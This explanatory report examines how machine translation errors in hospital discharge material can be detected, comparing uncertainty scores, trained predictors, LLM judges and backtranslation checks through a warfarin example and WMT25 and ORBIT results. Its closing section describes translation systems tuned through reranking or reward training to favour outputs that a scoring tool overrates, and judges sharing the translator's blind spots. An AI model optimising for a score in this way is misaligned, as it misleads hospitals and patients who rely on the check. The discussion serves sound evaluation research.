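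Major errors were still common across the systems that people evaluated. Annotators marked an average of 0.4 per segment in Chinese, 1.7 in Icelandic and 2.0 in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. Segments were typically about 100 words or longer. These counts can mislead, since Maasai averaged only 1.2 major errors per segment, fewer than Icelandic, presumably because a single error span can cover most of a paragraph. The 2026 competition extends the test to other small languages, including Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi (WMT26, *Eleventh Conference on Machine Translation*, 2026).

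The *Last Translation Benchmark* contains examples that leading systems still mistranslate. Contributors submitted 3,456 examples in 109 languages, each with a correct human translation and rules describing the specific mistakes to check for. Each example was tested on up to ten leading systems and could be submitted only if nearly all of them failed. For the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record," Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses, although the sentence makes clear that they are men.

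Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 29 models and passed about 42% of the examples in the benchmark's evaluation set, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed about a third. These figures don't measure typical quality, because the contributors chose sentences that break translation software. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues also used LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score a translation's overall quality. Gemini's translations of the same sentences averaged between 72 and 95 out of 100, depending on the judge. The gap between these scores and the pass rate shows how a general score can miss a specific failure.

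### Why an average says little about rare serious errors

Suppose one system translates 99 sentences perfectly, scoring 100 on each, but reverses a medication instruction in the hundredth and scores 0, for an average of 99. A second system makes every sentence slightly clumsy but keeps the meaning, and averages 97. A hospital that chose by average score would pick the first system, even though its error could kill a patient.

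Similarly, in the study by Martos and colleagues, the software's Chinese translations averaged 4.23 out of 5 for adequacy, and professional Vietnamese translations averaged 4.36. Yet 52% of the Chinese sections had clinically impactful errors, compared with 14% of the Vietnamese ones. The comparison is rough because different people graded the two languages, but the averages give little indication of so large a gap. An average over many kinds of text can also hide poor results on one kind. In WMT25, the best English-to-Estonian system scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech, where it may have been working from a faulty automatic transcript.

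Rare errors also take far more checking to measure. A few hundred segments can give a fairly precise average, but to show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one segment in 1,000, a hospital would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen segments and find no serious errors. At the pace of the professionals in the study by Popov and colleagues, who were reading paragraphs, this would take more than 300 hours for each language. Even at one serious error per 1,000 sentences, a hospital that gave 50 patients a day pages as long as those in the 2019 study would send out a serious error about every three days.

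## How automated quality signals are computed

Bilingual staff can't read every translated page, so a hospital needs software to pick out the translations most worth checking. The four main kinds of signal are the translation software's own uncertainty, the predictions of models trained on human ratings, the verdicts of language models prompted to judge the translation, and comparisons between the original and a backtranslation. These signals use different evidence and miss different errors.

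An invented example shows how these signals are computed. A physician types "Hold your warfarin today", meaning that the patient should skip the blood thinner. The software translates this as "Mantenga su warfarina hoy", which means "Keep taking your warfarin today". A correct translation would be "No tome warfarina hoy" ("Do not take warfarin today"). Khoong and colleagues found the same misreading of "hold" in a real Chinese translation. The scores below for the warfarin sentence are also invented, to show the arithmetic.

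### The translator's own uncertainty

Neural translation software writes a sentence one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate, given the source and the words already written. The simplest quality signal reuses these probabilities and needs no second model.

Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sentence, but this penalizes length. If every word has a probability of 0.95, a four-word sentence gets 0.81 and a 20-word sentence gets 0.36, although the software was equally sure of each word. The length-normalized version takes the logarithm of each probability and averages over the *T* words:

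score = (1/*T*) × Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the source and *y*ₜ is the word at position *t*. A score of 0 means complete certainty, and lower scores mean less certainty. The table shows the formula applied to the two Spanish versions, using natural logarithms.

| Translation (illustration) | First word | Second | Third | Fourth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantenga su warfarina hoy (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.08 |
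| No tome warfarina hoy (right) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.74 |

The wrong translation's score corresponds to a typical probability of 0.92 per word, compared with 0.48 for the right one, so the signal is higher for the dangerous version. The probabilities reflect which words tended to appear in the translations the software learned from. Outside hospitals, "hold" often means "keep", so software trained mainly on general text can assign a high probability to the wrong reading. Once it has written "Mantenga", the remaining words are easy to predict and raise the average further.

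The signal can also be too low for good translations. "No tome", "Suspenda" and "Deje de tomar" would all be acceptable ways to begin, but software that divides its probability among them gives each one a lower probability. In a long sentence, averaging can hide a single low-probability word. If one word out of 40 has a probability of 0.20 and the rest have 0.98, the score still corresponds to 0.94 per word.

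A related signal measures how much the software's output varies. The software can translate the sentence several times, choosing words partly at random, so that developers can compare the results. Developers can also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run, and record how much the probabilities change. Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021) report in *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* that Fomicheva and colleagues had earlier used dropout and found that translations tended to be better when the results varied less.

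Variation between samples reveals errors when the software alternates between two readings. But if nine of ten samples begin with "Mantenga", the output looks stable, because the software makes the same mistake nearly every time. A hospital that receives only finished text also can't compute either signal, because it can't see the word probabilities or rerun the software.

### Predictors trained on human ratings

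A second approach trains a separate model to predict how people would rate a translation. One widely used example comes from Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*. It scores a translation as follows:

1. It joins the translation and the source into one sequence and passes them through a multilingual encoder, a network that turns each word fragment into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context. Because the encoder processes both texts together, the numbers for "Mantenga" can depend on "Hold".
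2. It blends the results from the encoder's layers and takes the numbers for a special marker at the start, which serve as a summary of the whole pair.
3. A small network converts that summary into a single score. A version of the model also labels each translated word as OK or BAD.

The model is trained by regression onto human scores. It predicts a score *ŷ* for a translation that people have rated *y*, and the training procedure adjusts it to reduce the loss, ½(*y* − *ŷ*)². If people had rated the warfarin translation 0.2, a prediction of 0.9 would give a loss of 0.245, and a prediction of 0.3 would give a loss of 0.005.

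Rei and colleagues started with 657,000 translations in 24 language pairs from WMT's news competitions, each with a direct assessment (a rating from 0 to 100). They then used smaller collections, including MQM annotations. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, note that WMT's direct assessments came mostly from non-experts. Professional translators supplied its MQM annotations, but these cover only seven language pairs. Such training data may contain few sentences in which "hold" means "stop taking".

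*xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) predicts translation quality and also shows where the errors are. It labels each word fragment in the translation as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. It then joins neighboring flagged fragments into an error span and gives the span its most severe label. The model adds up the penalties for these errors, using the usual MQM values of 1 point for minor and 5 for major, and 10 for critical. It subtracts the total from 25, divides by 25 and replaces any negative result with 0. It then combines this score with others that it predicts directly.

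If the model marked "Mantenga" as a major error, the span-based score would be (25 − 5)/25 = 0.80. Five minor errors would give the same score. Labeling the "Mantenga" error critical instead of major would lower the score to 0.60.

Critical errors are scarce in human annotations, so Guerreiro and colleagues created artificial ones. They replaced some translations with random sentences or with unrelated translations on a similar subject, and in others they repeated a phrase up to ten times. These errors are much cruder than a single wrong verb, but the training data also included smaller deliberate changes, some of which altered the meaning.

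A model that labels only the words in a translation cannot mark an omission, because the missing words are not there to label. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English notice saying that train passengers would pay more "to travel AC and first class". The Malayalam translation left out that phrase, so it described a general rise in train fares. GemSpanEval, Juraska and colleagues' error-marking model, instead writes out a list of errors, in which it can quote the missing words from the source.

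Sindhujan and colleagues tried to teach models the reasons behind ratings. Three annotators rated each of 5,000 Malayalam translations and added short remarks such as "Missed some parts". A large language model expanded these remarks into explanations. The researchers then trained small language models to produce a score, a list of error types and an explanation, rewarding the models for matching the human ratings and the expanded explanations.

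### Why a quality score is not a probability of error

A score of 0.80 from one of these predictors is a predicted human rating, not a 20% chance that the translation is wrong, and its meaning depends on the scale. Some raters are stricter than others, so researchers standardize direct assessments before training. For xCOMET, Guerreiro and colleagues rescaled the standardized ratings so that 0 matched translations that every rater had scored 0 and 1 matched those that every rater had scored 100. Juraska and colleagues' scoring model, MetricX-25, takes the name of a rating scheme as part of its input, so it can give the same translation an MQM-style score or an ESA-style one.

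Training a model to minimize squared loss creates a further problem. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between 100 translations, of which 95 deserve a rating of 0.95 and five reverse the meaning and deserve 0.20. The single prediction that minimizes the loss is the average, 0.91. A physician might take this score to mean that a translation is slightly imperfect, when it is either very good or dangerous. To learn how often translations with a given score contain serious errors, a hospital would have to compare scores with bilingual reviews of its own texts.

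### Scores that come with a range

A predictor's score can also be uncertain. Glushkova and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent human ratings, correct translations that are far from literal, and text that differs from anything in the training data. They therefore modified COMET, a predictor related to CometKiwi, to return a range instead of a single number.

In one study, researchers scored the same translation many times, either by running the scoring model repeatedly with dropout or by training several copies of it from different random starting points. They treated the scores as a sample from a bell curve and computed a 95% range, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Because the raw spread depends on technical choices, such as how much of the network dropout switches off, they rescaled it using translations with known human ratings.

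In one example, a poor Russian translation turned "She said, 'That's not going to work'" into something closer to "that's not willing to work". Human raters gave it −0.815 on a standardized scale, but ordinary COMET gave it 0.586. The modified model gave it a mean of 0.149 and a range from −0.92 to 1.22, which included the human rating. For a better translation, the range was narrower, from 0.673 to 1.374. The model had a human reference translation to compare with in this example, though the method works without one.

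A hospital can use a range to estimate the chance that a translation's true rating falls below some level. Suppose the repeated scores for the warfarin translation had a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The 95% range would run from 0.51 to 1.09, and the chance of a true rating below 0.60 would be about 9%. This is the probability of a low rating, not of a serious error. If every run missed the double meaning of "hold", the range would be narrow even though the score was wrong.

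### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can assess a translation without any training on ratings. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) describes GEMBA, a method that gives GPT models the source and the translation and requests a score from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). A script extracts the number from the reply and, if it finds no valid score, queries the model again with more randomness.

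The scores are less precise than a 100-point scale suggests. When GPT-4 scored translations without a reference translation, about 60% of its scores were exactly 95. This matters little when comparing two systems over thousands of segments, because the better system will get more 95s. But it is a serious weakness when deciding which pages to check first, since most would tie. If the warfarin translation received a 95, its score would not distinguish it from a good translation.

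A later version, *GEMBA-MQM* by Kocmi and Federmann (2023), has the model list errors instead. The prompt gives the model the role of an annotator, lists the error categories and includes the same three worked examples for every language pair. The model quotes each error and labels it critical, major or minor.

For the warfarin sentence, the judge might return "accuracy/mistranslation: Mantenga". The severity rating is harder to predict. The prompt defines critical errors as those that "inhibit comprehension" and major errors as those that disrupt the flow, but "Mantenga su warfarina hoy" is easy to understand and flows well. Taken literally, these definitions would make a reversed instruction a minor error, so a judge could find the mistake and still underrate its severity.

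The choice of error categories also affects which errors the model marks. Kocmi and Federmann initially included a category for local conventions such as currency and date formats. The model marked "euros" as an error in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about an admission price, perhaps because the Czech Republic does not use the euro. When they dropped the category, the model assigned about half of those errors to other categories and no longer marked the rest.

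FACET, from Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, splits the work into three separate passes by the same model, GPT-4.1 mini:

- **Accuracy.** The model receives the source and the translation of one segment and looks for changes of meaning.
- **Fluency.** The model receives only the translated segment and looks for errors in grammar, spelling, word choice and so on.
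- **Consistency.** The model receives the whole translated document, without the source, and checks whether each name or term stays the same throughout.

The model rates each error from 1 to 4, where 3 means the reader is misled and 4 means the translation is unfaithful. A program then discards the mildest consistency errors, merges the three lists, and adds up the ratings. The segment's score is the negative of that total. In the warfarin example, the fluency pass should find nothing. If the accuracy pass rated "Mantenga" at 4, the score would be −4. If the accuracy pass missed it, the score would be 0 and FACET would label the segment error-free.

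The accuracy prompt includes a warning that fluent literal translations are the errors most often missed, and "Mantenga" is one. But it also instructs the model to report only errors it is certain of and to accept any defensible translation. The consistency pass would offer little protection because it tracks names, terms and fixed expressions. If the same page later told the patient not to take warfarin, detecting that contradiction would be outside the pass's task.

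Kim and colleagues show another gap using a Czech article about a workshop that made metalworking files. The German translation called it a brush factory in one segment and a grinding shop in the next. The consistency pass caught the change of name, but the accuracy pass flagged neither mistranslation. If the translation had said "brush factory" throughout, FACET would not have flagged the name.

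ORBIT combines judgments from different models. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, first designed a version that makes a single request to one model. The request contains brief instructions, a severity scale and two worked examples that together cover most kinds of error. Professional linguists annotated the examples and settled their disagreements. When the examples instead used hastier annotations from a WMT competition, the model was worse at finding errors than it was with no examples.

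The larger version sends the translation to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro separately, then has Claude merge their three reports into one. It costs about 17 cents per segment, compared with nearly $5 for a professional annotator. A majority vote would be cheaper but hard to define. For the warfarin sentence, one model might mark "Mantenga" as critical, another might mark "Mantenga su warfarina" as major, and the third might report nothing. Before counting votes, a program would need rules to decide whether the first two had found the same error and which severity to keep. The merging model makes those decisions case by case, so the result depends on which model does the merging.

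GEMBA was based on the idea that a model that can translate might also be able to tell good translations from bad ones. By the same logic, a model that would misread "hold" may approve "Mantenga". Using three models reduces this risk when they make different mistakes, but if all three misread the word, there is no report of the error for the merging step to keep. Context might help, such as a line elsewhere on the page saying that the patient's blood was too thin, but GEMBA and FACET's accuracy pass assess each segment separately, so the judge would not be given that line.

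### Comparing the original with a backtranslation

People already use backtranslation informally, and software can automate the comparison between the backtranslation and the original. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes BT-Score, which measures how similar the two are using a method called BERTScore. BERTScore turns each word into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context, matches it with the most similar word in the other sentence, and averages the similarities.

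Suppose "Hold your warfarin today", meaning don't take it, is translated as "Mantenga su warfarina hoy", which is translated back into English as "Keep your warfarin today". Three of the four words match the original, and "keep" is close to some meanings of "hold", so the similarity score might be 0.95. A correct Spanish translation would come back as "Do not take warfarin today", which shares only two words with the original and could easily score lower. The score gives no special weight to the words that determine what the patient does.

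AskQE addresses this by comparing answers to questions about the two texts. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the separate facts in the source. A second model checks each one against the source and discards any that contradict it, leaving an average of about three.
2. A language model, Llama 3 70B, writes questions based on the source and the remaining facts.
3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
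4. Llama answers every question twice, once from the source and once from the backtranslation.
5. A program measures how similar each pair of answers is, from 0 to 1, and averages the results.

For *N* questions, the score is (1/*N*) × Σ D(*A*ₛ, *A*ᵦ), where *A*ₛ is the answer from the source, *A*ᵦ is the answer from the backtranslation, and D is a similarity measure, such as the word overlap used in the table.

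| Question (illustration) | Answer from the original | Answer from the backtranslation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the patient take warfarin today? | No | Yes | 0 |
| Which medicine is the instruction about? | Warfarin | Warfarin | 1 |
| When does the instruction apply? | Today | Today | 1 |

The average is 0.67. In a longer segment with eight questions, one contradiction would still leave a score of 0.88. The pair of conflicting answers is more informative than the average because it shows a physician who reads only English exactly what has changed.

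The result depends on which questions the model generates. In the COVID-19 material that Ki and colleagues used for development, only 15.7% of questions were about whether something was true. If the question were instead what the patient should do with the warfarin, the answers might be "Hold it" and "Keep it", which word overlap would score as half right. Ki and colleagues also found that AskQE had difficulty detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". A patient might wait too long if the translation said to return for "very severe" pain where the original said "severe".

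Both comparison methods rely on a faithful backtranslation. Ki and colleagues expect that a good system is unlikely to hide an error when translating back and will at worst add new ones, making the signal too cautious. The warfarin sentence could be an exception. Spanish uses "mantenga" for holding a door open, so the software might translate the sentence back as "Hold your warfarin today". This would match the original exactly, and both BT-Score and AskQE would give a perfect score.

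AskQE could also fail with an accurate backtranslation. If the model answering the questions took "hold" to mean "keep", it would answer "Yes" from both texts. The same misreading of an English word can cause all four kinds of signal to fail, so a hospital may not prevent such failures by requiring several signals to agree. Their agreement is strong evidence only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

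## How well the signals catch serious errors

A hospital needs to know what share of serious errors a quality signal flags, called its recall, and how often it raises false alarms. Recall varies widely. In a test on English-to-Russian translations, Popov and colleagues found that xCOMET flagged about a third of the errors that professional linguists considered severe, while three language models working together flagged 82%. Most studies report a signal's agreement with human scores instead of its recall, and agreement can be high even when the signal misses every serious error.

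### Why a high correlation can hide missed errors

Suppose people score 1,000 translations. Ten reverse an instruction and get a score of 20. The other 990 are harmless and get scores spread evenly between 60 and 100. A signal matches the human scores exactly for the 990 but gives each of the ten an 80. Its correlation with the human scores would be 0.89, or above 0.98 if researchers compared only the order of the translations. Yet about half of the harmless translations would get lower signal scores than the dangerous ones. A hospital that checked the 100 translations with the lowest signal scores would find none of the ten.

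Mistakes can also cancel out in a tool's score. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) point out that a tool can miss a real error, flag a false one elsewhere, and still give the translation the right score. For example, "Mantenga su warfarina hoy" wrongly tells a patient to keep taking warfarin. A tool might miss the real error, "Mantenga", and mark "warfarina" as a major error instead. The MQM score would be the same as if it had found the real error.

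### The WMT25 evaluation

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of quality signals. It covered 48 scoring tools and 16 language pairs, using the translations and human annotations from WMT25's general translation competition. The organizers measured how often each tool's scores matched human judgments about which of two translation systems was better, giving more weight to clear differences. They also measured how often the scores matched human judgments about which of two translations of the same segment was better, or whether the two were equally good.

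The table shows average scores for some of the tools over the 14 language pairs that had human reference translations. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 when comparing systems.

| Tool | What it compares or reads | Comparing systems | Comparing translations of a segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source and translation | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Claude 4 | Source and translation | 0.83 | 0.35 |
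| GEMBA-v2 | Source and translation | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| CometKiwi | Source and translation | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| chrF | Translation and human reference | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Language models were good at ranking translation systems, which would help a hospital choose software but not decide which pages to check. For single segments, the best tools were simple ones such as chrF, which counts the short strings of letters that a translation shares with a human translation. A hospital can't use chrF to check a new page because it would need a human translation of that page first.

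The organizers included Sentinel-cand, a tool designed to work without the source text, to test the evaluation itself. It can't detect whether "start taking" should have been "stop taking". Even so, it did slightly better than CometKiwi and GPT-4.1 at comparing translations of a segment, and much better than Claude 4. A respectable result on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a tool checks meaning at all. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain the poor segment-level results, but suggest that the difficult source texts, longer segments and wider range of languages may have contributed.

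Tools did worse still at marking where the errors were. The organizers compared the characters each tool marked with those human annotators had marked. They scored the tools by F1, which combines precision (the share of the tool's marks that were right) and recall (the share of the annotators' marks that the tool found). Google's GemSpanEval had the best average F1 among the main entries, at 13%, while a second human annotator averaged 47%. In English-to-Chinese translations, GemSpanEval found only 3% of the text that annotators had marked as wrong.

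The human figure varied widely by language. It was 93% for Maasai, where annotators often marked whole segments as wrong, but only 12% for Chinese. Perrella and colleagues warn that the overall figure may be too high, because the same person may have annotated some translations twice.

Lavie and colleagues also tested whether tools could pick out catastrophic translations, which they defined as those people scored below 10 out of 100. They used the cutoff that worked best for each tool. In Serbian, GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 74%, compared with 86% for a second annotator. In Egyptian Arabic, Claude 4 reached 77%, but a tool that read only the English source reached 76%. So many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic that flagging nearly everything would have worked about as well. In Russian, no tool exceeded 16% and the second annotator reached only 13%, so people hardly agreed on which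 translations were catastrophic.

A translation that scores below 10 isn't always dangerous. Some systems wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, or standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and many patients could still read such a page. A fluent page with one wrong dose would put them at greater risk, yet it might score far higher. WMT (2026) has since added a task in which tools must identify error-free segments.

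### What the challenge sets exposed

For WMT25, researchers also submitted challenge sets, which are collections of examples designed to make scoring tools fail. One of them, CoDrift, contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent text unrelated to the source. Lavie and colleagues report that CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. The same weakness could cause the tools to miss invented advice that follows several correct sentences on a discharge page.

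GAMBIT+ tests scoring tools for gender bias, using pairs of translations that differ only in whether a worker is a man or a woman, where the source doesn't specify. An unbiased tool should score both almost identically, but all the tools in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference. The average gap, on a normalized scale, ranged from under 4% for some tools to over 100% for one. Most tools scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for jobs such as nursing and cleaning.

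A third set, SSA-MTE, has human ratings for 11 language pairs involving languages of sub-Saharan Africa. Most tools' scores had correlations below 0.4 with these ratings. For translation from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, correlations fell to about 0.1. chrF, which simply matches letters, did about as well as MetricX-25, the best of the trained tools. The signals are therefore weakest in languages where translation software also tends to make the most mistakes and bilingual reviewers may be hardest to find.

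### The ORBIT study

Popov and colleagues measured recall on severe errors directly. They took 300 English passages from WMT's 2024 and 2025 competitions, each with two Russian translations by language models, commercial services or human translators. They favored passages whose translations disagreed, so the sample is harder than everyday text. It covers fiction, news, speech and social media, but not medicine.

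Three professional linguists independently marked the errors in each translation and rated them from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical). The researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as severe. They treated two linguists' annotations as the gold standard, compared the third's with each, and averaged the results. They scored the tools the same way. A tool got credit for finding an error if its mark overlapped the linguist's by at least one character.

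| Annotator or tool | Severe errors found (recall) | Marks rated severe that matched a severe error (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| WMT's own annotators | 26.6% | 62.8% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 33.5% | 36.8% |
| GEMBA-MQM | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| ORBIT, one model call | 74.7% | 63.5% |
| ORBIT, three models merged | 82.0% | 70.6% |

In this test, GEMBA-MQM and the single-call version of ORBIT both ran on GPT-5.4, so the 30-point gap between them comes from the prompt, with its different instructions and carefully annotated examples. If a hospital knows only which language model a vendor uses, it can't reliably predict how many errors the vendor's tool will catch.

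The expert's 65.3% measures agreement between experts. If one linguist rates a phrase as a severe error and another sees nothing wrong, either could be right, and the three linguists never met to settle such differences. ORBIT's higher figure shows that it marked more of what experts had objected to, not that it was better at recognizing dangerous errors.

Recall in this study also does not depend on the severity rating a tool gives an error, so a tool that marked a reversed instruction as trivial would get full credit. Counting only marks rated 3 or higher lowered recall from 74.7% to 61.3% for the single-call version and from 65.3% to 54.0% for the expert. On another 600 translations, the three-model version marked 8.1 errors per translation, compared with 5.6 for experts working unaided, but it rated fewer of them as major (0.78 per translation, against 1.00). A hospital that received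 alerts only for errors the tool rated as serious would miss some serious errors that the tool had found but underrated.

Even the three-model version missed 18% of severe errors. Each linguist marked about 1.1 severe errors per translation, so the tool missed roughly one for every five translations. Easier text would have fewer errors to miss, but a larger share of alerts would be false. If severe errors were ten times rarer and the tool raised the same number of false alarms per page, its precision would fall from 71% to about 19%.

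Five of the six researchers work at Yandex, whose translation service produced 52 of the 600 translations. Some of the researchers had also designed the annotation scheme. The team chose ORBIT's prompt, models and merging step partly by comparing results on the same 600 translations, which probably makes the chosen version look better than it is. They have published the annotations and prompts, so others can check the results.

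### Results in other languages

The researchers then ran the finished tool on five other language pairs, using annotations WMT had already published. In the table, recall covers major and critical errors, and precision covers all errors.

| Language pair | Recall, second human annotator | Recall, GEMBA-MQM | Recall, ORBIT (three models) | Precision, second human annotator | Precision, ORBIT (three models) |
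|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 49% | 43% | 62% | 41% | 36% |
| Chinese to English | 63% | 47% | 68% | 42% | 48% |
| Czech to German | 29% | 24% | 54% | 36% | 23% |
| English to Italian | 37% | 30% | 79% | 20% | 11% |
| English to Chinese | 18% | 44% | 60% | 18% | 9% |

ORBIT again had higher recall than a human annotator in every pair, but its recall never reached 82%. Merging three models raised recall by at most five points over a single call, and it did not help in Chinese-to-English. Precision held up in only some pairs. In English-to-Chinese, the direction used for the discharge page, ORBIT missed 40% of major errors, and more than 90% of its marks matched nothing the annotator had marked.

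Some of those unmatched marks may be real errors, because the gold standard for the last three pairs came from ESA annotators, who mark relatively few errors. In the Russian sample, WMT's annotators found only about a quarter of the errors that experts considered severe. But language models also raise too many alarms. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) found them overly critical of Chinese-to-English translations. Without more careful annotation of the Chinese sample, nobody can say how many of ORBIT's marks were false alarms.

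Automatic scores are also less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) tested them on texts about chemistry, a subject new to the scoring tools. The scores' agreement with human annotators was between 0.78 and 0.83, while agreement among humans was 0.96. Hospital abbreviations and drug instructions could have a similar effect on tools tuned on news and social media.

### What counts as finding an error

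Researchers disagree about when a tool and a person have marked the same error. Suppose an expert marks "Mantenga" in the warfarin sentence, and a tool marks "Mantenga su warfarina". Perrella and colleagues compare four rules:

- **Exact match** gives the tool no credit, because the two marks have different ends.
- **Any overlap** gives it full credit. This is the rule behind the main ORBIT figures.
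- **Partial credit** gives it a recall of 1 for covering all of "Mantenga". Its precision is 0.38, because only 8 of the 21 characters it marked belong to the error.
- **Character counting**, which WMT25 used, pools the marked characters from all errors, so long errors count for more than short ones.

Counting characters is the least suitable way to measure recall for a hospital. If a page contains one wrong digit in a dose and a clumsy phrase of 59 characters, a tool that finds only the phrase has a recall of 98%.

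The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. One WMT25 entry ranked first of 13 tools under exact match and twelfth under WMT25's own rule. Perrella and colleagues also showed that some rules give worse tools higher scores. When they lengthened a tool's marks at both ends, its score under the any-overlap rule rose. When they deleted some of its marks at random, its score also rose if they calculated F1 for each translation separately and then averaged, because many translations contained no errors and a tool that marks nothing in such a translation gets a perfect score for it. They recommend partial credit, averaged over all errors in the test.

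Popov and colleagues recalculated their results with partial credit. Recall fell by only about two points for the three single-call versions they tested, but precision fell by 14 to 20 points because ORBIT tends to mark longer stretches than experts do. The expert lost about five points on each measure and did slightly better than the versions running on Claude and Gemini. The claim that ORBIT matches experts therefore depends partly on the matching rule, though its high recall does not. Recall matters more than precision to a hospital that sends flagged pages to a translator, because the translator would read the whole sentence anyway.

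Perrella and colleagues found that human annotators usually beat language models, by up to ten F1 points in English-to-German translation. They used some older models and simpler prompts than ORBIT's, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

### Omissions, names, numbers and negation

A signal can have high recall overall and still be weak on one kind of error. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compares four language models with human annotators on English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. On major errors, three of the four agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (an F1 of 0.41 to 0.43, against 0.45). On omissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.30, close to the human figure of 0.36, but the other three scored between 0.06 and 0.15. All four scored zero on text the software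 had left untranslated.

No tool or human annotator scored above 0.10 on errors in the format of names, dates and currencies. These errors were rare, and a tool got no credit if it found one but put it in a different category, so the low scores don't measure how often a tool would miss a wrong name or date altogether.

Planting errors avoids this dependence on annotators, because researchers know what they changed. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) planted errors in operator manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages. Each test item had one change, such as a service interval of 300 hours instead of 30, "switch on" instead of "switch off", or "may be connected" instead of "must not be connected". Other changes weakened "must" to "should", swapped a unit or dropped a condition such as "after cleaning".

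Oksanen trained a small language model to compare the English with its translation and report differences. It caught most of the planted errors, but was weak on units and on changes to numbers that differed from those in its training. A simple program that compared the numbers and units in the two texts caught these changes, but also flagged harmless rewording. On real Finnish translations, most of the model's alerts were false because it mistook normal Finnish phrasing for changes of meaning.

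Oksanen also trained the same model to backtranslate the manuals. The trained version hid many planted errors that the untrained one had revealed, especially weakened obligations, even though its translation-quality scores rose. One likely reason is that manuals reuse text. In the two test manuals, 69% and 42% of the text units also appeared word for word in the training manuals, so the model could reproduce a familiar English sentence even when the translation it was given had a different meaning. Hospitals reuse standard wording too, so a hospital that trained a backtranslator on its own discharge instructions could have the same problem.

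Real errors may be harder to catch than the planted ones, because the model that screened the planted errors favored short changes in one place and rejected many valid ones that were longer or more complex.

Earlier tests also found weaknesses. Oksanen cites a 2021 WMT competition on critical errors in which the best English-to-German system reached a Matthews correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In another test, a strong QE model missed deleted negations and words replaced by their opposites. In the study by Mehandru and colleagues, QE exposed a critical error in a medication instruction less often than backtranslation did. Some developers now add deliberate errors to training data to train tools to detect them. One such method, SMAUG, alters numbers, names and negation.

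### When the judge and the translator make the same mistake

A judge may misread a sentence in the same way as the translator, partly because language models learn from overlapping text. In the *Last Translation Benchmark*, leading systems turned male nurses into women when translating into Czech. Scoring tools in GAMBIT+ often preferred the feminine version for nursing jobs, and a tool with that bias could prefer this mistranslation to the correct version.

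The ORBIT results also suggest that different models miss many of the same errors. On their own, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 74.7%, 72.2% and 67.8% of severe errors. If their misses were unrelated, together they would find almost 98%, but their merged report contained 82%. Shared misses probably account for part of the gap, though the merging step may also have discarded some correct findings, and some "errors" may be phrases that only one linguist disliked.

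*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) lists self-preference and bias toward models of the same family among the known problems of LLM judges. None of this evidence shows how often a judge misses the errors that a related translator makes. Measuring that would require pairing each judge with related and unrelated translators and counting the serious errors it missed.

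### Translators tuned to please the score

Developers use quality scores to improve translation software as well as to check it. In reranking, the software produces several candidate translations, a scoring tool rates them, and the software outputs the highest-rated one. Developers can also train the software by rewarding it for translations that score well. Both methods can improve quality, but they also favor translations that the tool overrates.

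Suppose the software produces both "No tome warfarina hoy", which is correct, and "Mantenga su warfarina hoy", which is dangerous. If the scoring tool gives the first 0.85 and the second 0.90, reranking selects the dangerous one. A hospital that then used the same tool as a safety check would see the 0.90 and be reassured. The check would add no new information, because the software had already chosen the translation for its high score.

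Lavie and colleagues recalculated how well each tool ranked the WMT25 translation systems after removing those that developers might have tuned to automatic scores. Agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.77 for COMET-22, a common target for tuning, and from 0.71 to 0.76 for MetricX-25. It hardly changed for GPT-4.1 and chrF, which developers are less likely to have used as targets. It rose most, from 0.57 to 0.68, for Sentinel-cand, whose only input is the translation. Tuning may therefore produce a style of writing that scoring tools overrate, regardless of the source text.

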